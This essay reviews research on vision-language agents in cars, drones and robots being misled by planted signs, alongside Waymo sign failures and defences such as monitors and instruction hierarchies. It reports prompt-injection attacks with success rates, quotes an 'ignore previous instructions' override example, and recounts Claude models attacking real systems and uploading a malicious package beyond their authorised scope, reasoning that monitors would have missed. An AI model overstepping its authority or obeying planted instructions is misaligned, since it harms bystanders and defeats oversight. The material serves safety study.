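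A driver who doubts the person in the jacket can still demand more proof before obeying "Go" than before obeying "Stop". But if an impostor waves everyone down a side street, drivers have little reason to refuse, based on either the request or the scene.

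## What happens when AI driving agents meet misleading signs

When researchers gave AI models orders that the scene contradicted, the models often obeyed. Nobody has measured how many human drivers would do the same. In other tests, models ignored warnings they should have followed, which can be just as dangerous on a road.

### Orders that contradict the scene

Burbano and colleagues tried the "Proceed" placard as part of a larger set of tests on two vision-language models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a small model that anyone can download. For the driving tests they used DriveLM, a method of questioning the model about a street photograph, first about details such as whether there is a pedestrian, and then about what the car should do. They picked photographs in which a wrong answer could lead to a collision and digitally added misleading signs.

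The researchers also tested a small robot car in a university corridor. Another robot blocked its path, so the correct action was to stop. They printed signs, put them on the other robot or to the side, and took photographs with the car's camera in varying light.

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model did what the planted sign called for. The "no sign" column shows how often the model gave the same answer without the sign.

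| Test | Model | No sign | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street photographs | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| Street photographs | InternVL2.5 | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

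The signs changed InternVL2.5's answers less often than GPT-4o's, but InternVL2.5 was often wrong even without a sign, so it is not necessarily the safer driver. The signs worked about as well on street photographs that the researchers had not used to prepare them. GPT-4o was again easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues think is because it reads better.

GPT-4o's explanations are more worrying than the percentages. In the corridor, it described the robot ahead and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still advised moving forward because the sign suggested this was safe. The model had identified the evidence against the sign and disregarded it. It also treated the sign's instruction to go as a statement that the way was clear.

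A planted sign caused a similar failure at a crossing. The system braked for the traffic light and the pedestrians when there was no planted sign, but when one was added, it chose to turn left through the people crossing and explained that the traffic signal indicated a left turn. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English produced the same answer. In another photograph, the system followed a planted sign instead of a genuine stop sign. These are single examples, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

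The study also covered drones. In one simulation, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and the other covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when neither had a sign. When the researchers added a sign to the other roof saying it was safe, the drone landed there in 92 percent of flights. The model's stated reason was that the clear roof looked empty but lacked "any explicit indication" of safety. Empty roofs almost never have signs, so the lack of one is no evidence of whether a roof is safe.

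In another drone test, the task was to find a police car, and the researchers put a police label on a civilian car. GPT-4o accepted the label in 92 percent of trials. The false label was plausible, and a person seeing the same picture might well have accepted it too.

### How much the percentages can bear

The researchers achieved the high success rates with signs they had refined by testing them on the models. Some plain placards failed, including the first "Proceed" sign. So 82 percent is roughly what a determined attacker could achieve after testing signs on the same model, and someone who put up an untested handwritten sign would probably do worse.

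Any comparison with human drivers is limited because Burbano and colleagues had no human control group, and nobody has worked as hard to find signs that fool people as signs that fool AI agents. A fair comparison would let the attacker refine the deception for human drivers too, perhaps by adding a reflective jacket and traffic cones.

The street results also depend on how the researchers decided which answer was correct. They ran the system eleven times on each unaltered photograph and took its most common answer as correct. The figures therefore measure how often a sign changed the system's usual decision. A change counts as a safety failure only if the usual decision was safe, which is likely in most cases given the choice of photographs.

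The robot car test compared a misleading sign with no sign. A harmless sign of the same size would have been a better control, because it would have shown how much of the effect came from the message.

The study used little more than a hundred images, and the driving tests used only still ones. A driver approaching a crossing sees the people on it for several seconds and has several chances to reconsider. But extra time may not help the models. In the landing simulation, the sign still misled the drone even though its view kept changing as it flew.

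### Ignoring the signs that matter

These tests measured only one of the two errors. Burbano and colleagues reject blocking all text as a general defence because it would also stop robots from following road workers' signs.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured both errors in seven models. They use "trust boundary confusion" to mean an agent's failure to tell which messages in its surroundings should count. They call wrongly obeying a message a "fail-open" error and wrongly ignoring one a "fail-closed" error. A car that makes a fail-closed error drives past a "Road closed" sign, although the term sounds like a machine shutting itself down to be safe.

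Most of their tests did not involve driving. In one set, the model received a photograph and a request to edit it, for example by changing someone's hair colour, and had to plan the steps. In the other, it planned household tasks for a robot, such as putting a credit card on a shelf. The researchers added text to each picture that was either helpful, such as a copyright warning or a notice that the microwave was out of use, or misleading, such as an order to throw the credit card in the bin. They counted a plan as following the text if it was closer to what the text called for than to the user's request.

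They also tested a defence that splits the work into three steps. The first lists any text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's request to decide whether they are helpful or misleading, and the third writes the plan accordingly. The table shows how often each model followed each kind of text.

| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Helpful text, no defence | Misleading text, with defence | Helpful text, with defence |
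|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Chang and colleagues don't state which task these figures cover, but they almost certainly come from the 250 image-editing cases. The accuracy rates they report alongside these figures for the judging step, such as 99.2 and 88.8 percent, are possible with 250 cases but not with the 100 household cases.

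GPT-5 followed no misleading text, but it also ignored more than 96 percent of the helpful text, so its resistance didn't come from telling the two apart. Most of the models could find and read over 80 percent of the added text when asked to, so an inability to read the text doesn't explain the results either.

The placement of the text may explain some of these failures. The researchers printed it in white in the bottom right-hand corner of the picture, where it would have looked like a caption. An assistant with a clear request from its user might reasonably treat a caption as part of the picture. A "Road closed" board on a barrier is harder to dismiss, so the 3.7 percent doesn't measure how often GPT-5 obeys road signs.

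Chang and colleagues also conclude that most models were more easily misled than helped. In the table, this is true only of Claude, so the conclusion must depend mainly on the household tasks.

### Separating seeing from judging

The defence, which resembles a driver's context check, needed both the step that lists the text and the step that judges it. With only the listing step, Gemini followed misleading text in 36 percent of cases, up from 5.5 percent. Copying out the words seems to have made Gemini treat them more like instructions. With only the judging step, Gemini and Claude followed almost no text, helpful or misleading. GPT-5's rate of following helpful text rose to 21 percent with the listing step alone, 66 percent with the judging step alone, and 97 percent with both.

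The judging step is worth having because a cruder defence can block helpful text as well as misleading text. On GPT-4o, a filter that removed any text it found in the picture reduced the success of both kinds to zero.

But the 97 percent comes partly from help that a car wouldn't have on an unfamiliar road, where nobody has sorted the messages in advance. The researchers knew what kinds of message the test would contain, and they wrote separate instructions for each kind of task, with rules about which messages should override the user.

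The judging step also classifies text only as helpful or misleading. The system follows text it judges helpful instead of the user's request, and completely ignores text it judges misleading. Human drivers usually do something in between, as they do at a green light when people are still crossing.

The defence is also slow, because it runs a model three times, while the ordinary system runs one only once. If each extra run took half a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 14 metres before acting. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the delay and suggest using smaller models for the first two steps.

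Their evidence about driving consists of two edited street scenes. In one, the user told the car to drive ahead, but an unprotected system turned right because a roadside advertisement contained an arrow and the words "turn right". In the other, the system drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The defence corrected both mistakes. Making the system either more sceptical or more obedient would have helped with one mistake and made the other more likely.

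A real robot arm running on GPT-4o had the same problem. Asked to put a toy rabbit in a box, it ignored a handwritten note saying that the paint was still wet. It also refused a harmless request because of words in a nearby artwork. Here too, the defence fixed the examples shown. Chang and colleagues plan to study people's judgements, but like Burbano and colleagues, they had no human participants to compare with the machines.

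### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the leading models in these two studies. Newer ones may do better, but not necessarily, since the table shows that GPT-5 was far worse than the older GPT-4o at following helpful text. There appears to be no published test of how the leading models of late 2026 respond to misleading road signs.

The closest recent work studies ordinary driving scenes rather than false signs. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open-source models on driving decisions with and without a picture, and also changed details such as the weather. The models often relied on what usually goes with the words of a question, responded little to changes in the scene, and answered confidently without a picture. A model that gives much the same answer without seeing the road can't be checking the context.

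*Robusto-2* (2026) asked people and models the same questions about driving videos from Lima and New York, providing the human comparison that the sign studies lack. For one New York video, Google's Gemini and the human participants gave similar ratings of how well a self-driving car would cope, but some of Gemini's answers about the rules of the road referred to a traffic light that wasn't there. Adding misleading signs to videos like these would make a much better test than photographs, and human participants could watch the same videos.

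### Robotaxis on public roads

Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, so there is some evidence from real streets. Much of it concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's cars don't rely solely on a vision-language model, and their mistakes don't show that the placard would work on them.

The closest example of an absurd sign in this record is a T-shirt. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes how Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo cars to stop by wearing a picture of a stop sign. According to CarExpert, one car stayed put until he walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers objected that it had stopped because a pedestrian was near the road, so Carr repeated the test from the footpath. He was still close to traffic, but the car's response when he hid the shirt suggests that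 the picture mattered.

Most human drivers would surely have driven past Carr, but the car's mistake did little harm. The same mistake would be more serious if someone used the trick to trap a passenger.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with people who have real authority to direct traffic. In January 2025, Futurism reported on a video of a Waymo car that stopped in front of a construction worker and didn't turn left. The worker was giving hand signals while holding a stop sign towards the car. A human driver would probably have worked out whether to follow the sign or the hand signals, but with less confidence than people watching the video.

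A more serious case led to one of the company's recalls in November 2026. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a collision that happened after a car had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Human drivers know that an officer's order still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. Waymo finished updating its software to correct the fault on 6 November.

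School buses caused a similar problem. In the United States, a bus letting children on or off flashes red lights and extends a small stop sign on an arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Waymo cars that stopped for such buses, or began to, and then drove on while the signals were still active. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's repair had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had made the repair.

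### When the road is closed

Road closures give the clearest evidence of cars wrongly ignoring valid signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing motorway ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones. On one day in May, seven more cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco by driving between the cones. Waymo said this happened because its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

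Waymo updated the software in June and began sending cars back onto freeways. Between 1 October and 9 November, there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes, according to Rivers. Another car briefly used the hard shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars and was still working on a repair at the end of November.

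Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. It also says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both claims may be right, since a car can be very good at avoiding collisions and still be poor at recognising where it shouldn't drive.

Traffic lights can also fail to give any instruction. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service.

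Requesting help with a puzzling sign is a good response for a single car, but it works badly when hundreds of cars do it at once for the same reason. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning. Waymo has since started giving its cars information about power cuts, which human drivers get by noticing that the shops are dark, so that the cars need to request help less often.

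These incidents can't show whether robotaxis handle signs better or worse than people do, because there is no count of the valid signs the cars obeyed and no comparable record of human drivers entering roadworks. The record also leans towards cars that ignore closures, since those errors can lead to a recall, while a car that stops for a T-shirt usually ends up in a funny video. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued after the power cut that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about its cars' failures.

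### The industry's reply

Companies that make self-driving systems say that attackers couldn't so easily use a sign to take control of a real car. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), a representative of Mobileye, which supplies such systems to carmakers, said the attack would matter only for a car that depended entirely on one AI model to see and drive. Mobileye combines several models with safety rules that it describes as mathematically provable. An unnamed source at another self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet relies solely on a vision-language model.

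One part of Mobileye's system proposes a route, another checks whether it is safe, and a third supplies an alternative if it isn't. In the company's illustration of the principle, the camera, the radar and the lidar (which measures distances with laser light) each produce a result on whether to brake, and the car follows the result that at least two of them produce.

Such a vote can be very reliable. If each sensor is wrong once in 100 times, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together only about three times in 10,000:

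3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

A misleading sign affects the camera but not the radar or lidar. They would still detect the pedestrians at the crossing, so the car should stop whatever was on the placard. This is a good answer to the most frightening result in the study by Burbano and colleagues if the radar and lidar checks can overrule the model that reads the sign, but Mobileye gave Ismail no test results showing that they can.

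The vote is less useful when a sign's meaning is in doubt. Radar can detect that a lane is empty, but not whether it is closed. Waymo's cars also carry cameras, radar and lidar, and still drove into construction zones. No collisions were reported in the later incidents, which suggests that the sensors detected obstacles well enough but the cars misinterpreted the rules.

Mobileye's mapping system collects information from many vehicles, so it can give a new sign less weight if other cars don't follow it. This would work well against a fake board that had stood by the road all day, but it would do little against a placard that someone held up a minute ago, because no other car would have passed it yet.

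Every genuine roadworks sign is also new at first. If the first few cars wrongly ignore a lane closure, later cars may learn from the map to do the same, much as drivers in a queue can copy one driver's mistake. Other drivers' speed is also a poor guide to the speed limit, since so many of them exceed it.

Rafay Baloch, who founded the security firm RedSec Labs, called the research "a wake-up call, not a crisis" and recommended letting other sensors override a wrong visual command. That seems about right for signs that tell a car to drive into something. The worst case Ismail imagines is a sign that sends robotaxis the wrong way down a one-way street. A good map would catch that error, but it would help less if the sign sent them down an ordinary, empty side street, where radar and lidar would detect no obstacle.

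## Which of these mechanisms AI agents lack

Radar can keep a car from hitting someone, but it can't detect that a sign is sending the car down the wrong street. That takes something like a driver's judgement. In their fast-food essay, published on Schneier on Security in January 2026, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe what such judgement consists of and why they think language models lack it.

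In the essay's example, a customer orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. According to the essay, three layers of defence protect the worker. Instincts give people a rough sense of risk and make them especially careful about anything they can't undo. Social learning teaches them a group's norms and whom to trust. Institutions train them for particular situations and teach them when to call a manager. People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop acting automatically and think again when something feels wrong.

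Drivers have similar defences. They slow down near people almost by instinct, they learn from others that a passer-by can't direct traffic, and they had to study the rules to get a licence.

According to Schneier and Raghavan, language models have a poorer notion of context than people do. A person separates what they see and hear from who is asking and what is appropriate in the situation, while a model reduces all this to similarities between pieces of text. Developers also design models to please the user and to give an answer rather than admit ignorance. They train them mainly for average cases, although security depends on rare ones. The essay mentions a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that a human worker would have laughed at.

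The essay relies on examples like this rather than measurements. An agent can "lack" a defence because it doesn't have the ability, because it has the ability but doesn't act on it, or because engineers built the ability into a separate system, as Mobileye did with its safety rules. An agent that can't recognise an absurd sign needs better training or a better design, while one that recognises the sign and obeys it anyway needs a stronger link between recognition and action. Schneier and Raghavan attribute overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, and the missing reflex to engineering. They say nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models.

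### Surprise in video models

Drivers' expectations about signs rest partly on how they expect the physical world to behave. Researchers have tried to measure such physical expectations in AI models that predict video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. It predicts a numerical summary of the hidden part rather than every pixel, so it can leave out unpredictable detail.

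The researchers showed V-JEPA the start of a video and had it predict a summary of what came next. They measured surprise as the prediction error, the difference between the predicted summary and the summary of what actually came next. As in the infant experiments, they paired each possible event with an impossible one, such as a ball that rolled behind a screen and never reappeared. V-JEPA passed if its error was larger on the impossible video.

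It passed on 98 percent of pairs in a test called IntPhys and on 66 and 62 percent in two others. Guessing would give 50 percent in each. Even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance. Language models that could watch video did little better than guessing when asked which video was impossible.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then made the test harder by using realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer.

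| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Humans | not given | 96.4% |

The human score is a majority vote among three people, and each AI score on IntPhys 2 is the best of several runs, so both are somewhat higher than a single person or run would typically get. V-JEPA's fall from 98 to 54 percent suggests that its predictions were reliable mainly in scenes much simpler than a busy street. No one appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of late 2026.

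Newer work casts doubt on whether prediction error measures surprise at all. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball stopped at platform height in some videos and kept falling in others. Stopping there is physically possible only with the platform, but V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping than for falling in both settings. Its error apparently depended on how the ball moved, regardless of whether the movement was possible.

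This is a problem for using surprise as an alarm. When Hristov and colleagues chose an error threshold on one set of scenes and applied it to another, it flagged about 69 percent of the normal videos.

An alarm should also go off for the right reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a model on videos from cameras worn by young children and compared its error over a whole video with its error at the place and time of the impossible event. The two measures gave different verdicts on 28.7 percent of 150 pairs early in training and on about 11 percent by the end. If a car used such a model, its overall error could rise near an absurd sign because of a passing bus rather than the sign.

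None of these tests included a road sign, and drivers' expectations rest on more than physics. Drivers also use what they know about people and institutions, such as which signs councils put up on village streets, and language models are trained on a lot of text about both. A current model would presumably say that no village has a speed limit of 900 km/h. Schneier and Raghavan likewise accept that a chatbot will answer "no" if someone describes the fast-food scene and asks whether the worker should hand over the money. Acting on that knowledge in the middle of a task is harder.

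### Evidence that doesn't change the action

Some of the best evidence of an AI agent failing to act on what it could recognise comes from computer security. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions were like a false road sign that drivers would find plausible, because they came from the people in charge and looked normal.

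Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It reached the real internet and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed the package. In its written reasoning, it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

The evidence that the systems were real wasn't hard to recognise. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised this evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

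Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When it added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to the upload, the model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of these replays, much as before. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned the original plan every time, but in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

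The timing of reminders also mattered. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

The interruption reflex was partly present. Mythos 5 reconsidered at one point, when it wrote that a website's defences against bots looked like the real internet and that uploading to the real library would not be okay. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation after all. Similarly, in Burbano and colleagues' corridor, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision but still advised moving forward.

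People also fail to use what they know, as the Moses illusion shows, but nobody has measured whether machines do so more often.

This behaviour varies between models, which suggests that it isn't a fixed property of language models. In another of the incidents, an internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and decided it was a full replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise based on the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that the exercise was a simulation. Because they were right about that, their lower rate may not carry over to real systems.

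All of these models were doing hacking exercises, with orders to attack something and without their usual safeguards. A self-driving car has no such orders, but it has a route to finish, and a tendency to continue a task already started could matter there too.

### Answers that barely depend on the scene

The models in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* often answered confidently without a picture, and they also tended to keep the same answer when the weather in a picture changed. The researchers added fog, rain or snow to photographs taken in clear weather and repeated the same yes-or-no questions. The six models changed 29.2 percent of their answers on average, with individual models ranging from 13.4 to 39.3 percent.

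These figures aren't error rates, because many answers should stay the same. Fog, for example, is a reason to turn on the headlights, but it doesn't change whether there is a lorry ahead. The researchers don't report how many answers should have changed. The scores on unedited photographs are more revealing. All six models did better at night than on clear days, despite the poorer visibility. The researchers suggest that the right answer at night is more often "yes", so a model can do well by recognising the type of scene and guessing.

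The models were also better at recognising things than at judging what those things meant for the driver. At junctions, one model, PaliGemma, correctly answered 78 percent of questions about what was visible but only 38 percent of those about hazards. But InternVL3 scored 81 percent on hazards, and all six models are small, so leading models may not have this weakness.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes how GPT-4o judged two of the objects that have confused self-driving systems. GPT-4o called a stop sign on a billboard normal because it took the sign for a useful safety reminder. In a picture of a truck carrying a traffic light, the only oddity it reported was that the truck was out of line. A human driver might also call the billboard normal. The billboard becomes dangerous when the software that controls the brakes treats the pictured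 sign as real and nothing overrides that software.

### Context checks as a separate system

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) used a projector to fool driver-assistance systems. A Tesla braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and a Mobileye device reported a projected sign as real. The camera software recognised the shapes but didn't check whether they belonged to real objects.

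To address this, the researchers built GhostBusters, a set of four small neural networks that separately examine an object's light, context, surface and depth and then combine their results. In the tests, it caught 99.4 percent of the projected objects with no false alarms. But a printed placard would probably get past most of these checks, because it is a real object with a real surface.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) deals with ordinary objects in odd places. Tesla cars had braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards, and trucks carrying traffic lights had confused them too. The researchers simulated such scenes, used a program to list what the car's camera saw, and asked a language model twice a second whether anything on the list might mislead the car.

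The language model caught 92 percent of the odd objects, while two conventional detectors caught 30 and 48 percent. The 92 percent is somewhat generous, because a single alarm at any moment while the object was in view counted as a success. The model also raised false alarms in 46 percent of its checks on drives with ordinary traffic lights. Much of the error came from the list, which sometimes placed a genuine sign on a billboard that didn't exist. With a perfect list, the model caught every odd object, and false alarms on those drives fell to 15 percent. So even in 2023, a language model could often identify which signs to ignore, and the weaker part was the program that listed what was there.

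Later researchers worked on speed. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) tested a fast detector on the same kinds of billboard and truck. The detector compared the car's observations with records of ordinary drives. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the time a vision-language model needed for one check from about 25 seconds to half a second. Their observer can hand control to a fail-safe system but doesn't drive the car itself. Shrinking a model to make it faster can make it unreliable, though. One compressed version did fairly well on still images but caught only 10.6 percent of anomalies in video.

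It matters more whether a car responds correctly to a scene than whether the scene is odd. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore showed a model only the part of a video before the car's response and asked what a good driver would do. The model then compared its answer with what the car did. For a stop sign painted on a billboard above a motorway, the model answered that the car should continue, so it flagged the car's stop as a mistake.

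This method was right on 83.0 percent of 235 AI-generated clips, compared with 74.5 percent when the model judged each video in a single step. It caught 77 percent of the car's mistakes and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the clips in which the car behaved well.

It is sensible for a monitor to decide what an agent should do before seeing what the agent did. Anthropic found that monitors reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. A monitor that has already committed to its own answer should be harder to persuade.

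However, in a variant of the test, Adejumo and colleagues' method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard in an unusual form, such as a fire hose across the road. The variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 650 metres. It could help engineers review recorded drives, but it was too slow to stop a car from obeying a placard.

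False alarms would be a problem even for a fast monitor, because most driving is uneventful. Suppose a car makes a mistake in 1 clip out of 1,000. If the monitor catches 77 percent of mistakes and raises false alarms on 12 percent of the other clips, it will raise about 156 false alarms for every real one. People also get false alarms, but a driver can often resolve them with a second glance.

### Where an instruction comes from

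Drivers use uniforms, materials and position to judge whether someone had the authority to give an instruction. A vision-language model has access to the same visible clues, but it converts images and written instructions into units called tokens and processes them in one sequence. It may be able to learn which tokens came from the camera and which from its operator. That distinction wouldn't separate a genuine stop sign from a prankster's placard, because both come from the camera and their tokens don't record who put them up.

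Schneier and Raghavan, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's website (Willison, 2025), argue that language models cannot mark some tokens as more privileged than others. Attackers can copy any special marks that developers put around trusted text, and they can claim a high rank if developers rank instructions by source.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed a well-known scheme for ranking instructions. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and then any text that the model finds while working, such as a web page or an e-mail. The model learns this ranking from examples. In some, an instruction planted in an e-mail conflicts with the user's request, and the correct response ignores the planted instruction. Others teach the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with the higher ones. Without these,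 it might learn to ignore everything with a low rank.

The software around the model assigns the rank according to how the text arrived, so an e-mail containing the words "message from the developer" still gets the rank of an e-mail. Designers can also label each token with a number for its rank, the sort of mark that Schneier and Raghavan say is missing. But the label doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the ranking. Training only makes this more likely, and a cleverly written e-mail may still get the model to violate it.

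Ranking instructions by source also suits e-mail better than roads. An officer's hand signal, a stop sign and a prankster's placard all reach the car through its camera, so a simple ranking would put them all at the bottom. A developer can address this with a high-ranking instruction to obey valid signs, which gives those signs some of the developer's authority. But the car still needs a context check to tell which signs are valid.

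Models do take authority into account to some extent. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise, and it almost never questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. It evidently took permission into account but lacked the common sense to check whether it had permission.

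Asking someone with more authority is easier to build in. Schneier and Raghavan say that an unsure worker asks the boss while a language model decides on its own, but Waymo's cars already ask people for confirmation at some dark traffic lights. For a drive-through, Schneier and Raghavan recommend an AI agent trained only to take food orders, which would pass everything else to a manager, because they think an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A restaurant can give up some intelligence, but a car in traffic can't easily do without any of the three.

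### Whether an agent needs a body

Schneier and Raghavan mention the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that progress will come from giving AI systems a physical presence and "world models", which predict how their surroundings will change. They suggest that real-world experience might make AI less naive. This is plausible because people learn what matters from the consequences of their actions, which a language model may only have read about. For example, a driver who has once braked too late is likely to brake earlier next time.

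Watching may be a poor substitute for acting, as the title of Xu and Cai's opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), suggests. The paper describes a V-JEPA model that was trained on about 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children and did poorly on the IntPhys 2 benchmark. The video showed much of what the children saw, but the model couldn't choose where to look, reach for a cup or feel it slip. The result is hard to interpret, however, because V-JEPA models trained on far more video also did poorly.

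In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that learning to predict video isn't enough. They tested 11 video-generating models on pairs of nearly identical pictures with different outcomes, such as a box just before or just past the point where it would fall off a table. A model had to continue both pictures correctly, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The best model averaged 18.3 percent. Its score rose to 73.7 percent when the researchers told it the outcome in advance, so it could often draw the right outcome but couldn't work out for itself what that outcome was.

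The same study is also evidence against the idea that the missing mechanism is a body. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model with no body, was shown the same kind of picture and answered in words. It changed its answer on 61 percent of the steps that crossed a tipping point and on only 15 percent of equally large steps that didn't. The video models changed their answers about equally often whether or not a step crossed a tipping point.

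Information about actions does not guarantee that a model's prediction error will rise only when it should, either. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a model that predicts what will follow from an action in simple simulated tasks. Its error rose, as it should, when an object suddenly jumped to a random place. Hristov and colleagues tested this model and two others like it. Giving the models the wrong action increased their error, so they were using the information. But changing the colours also increased their error, even though it made no difference to the physics.

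A body can also make an agent easier to attack. The camera and wheels on the robot car in the corridor let GPT-4o read a printed sign and act on it. A simple obstacle detector that couldn't read would have stopped the car. But GPT-4o had not learned to drive by using the wheels, so the result doesn't rule out that learning from collisions would help.

Drivers and AI agents can learn from the consequences of a mistake only if those consequences show that they made one. Hitting people at a crossing would show this immediately, and developers can let a car make that mistake in a simulator. But a driver who obeys a neighbour's fake "Road closed" board loses ten minutes and may never find out that the road was open. A robot that took the same detour would learn no more than the driver did.

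## Whether training on signs would protect against other manipulation

In training, a developer can tell the robot that the road was open all along, which it couldn't learn from taking the detour. With enough examples of good and bad signs, each labelled with the right answer, an agent should get better at telling them apart. The fourth premise is a much broader claim, that an agent with a driver's kind of common sense would also resist deceptive e-mails, impostors and people who try to persuade it gradually.

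Nobody appears to have trained an agent on road signs and then tried to deceive it in some other way. The nearest evidence comes from people trained to deal with fraud or hacked cars, and from AI models that learned to resist one kind of manipulation and then faced another.

### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the training. An agent that has practised on "Proceed" placards shows near transfer when it refuses an unfamiliar placard at a different crossing. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that look different and arise in a different setting, as when the same agent refuses an e-mailed request to change a supplier's bank details. Many tasks fall between the two, such as judging an impostor's hand signals.

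Training can carry over only if the two tasks share something that the agent has learned. A bad sign and other kinds of manipulation share less than it might seem:

| Manipulation | What could give it away | Where the agent would find this |
|---|---|---|
| "Proceed" placard | People are on the crossing | In the same picture |
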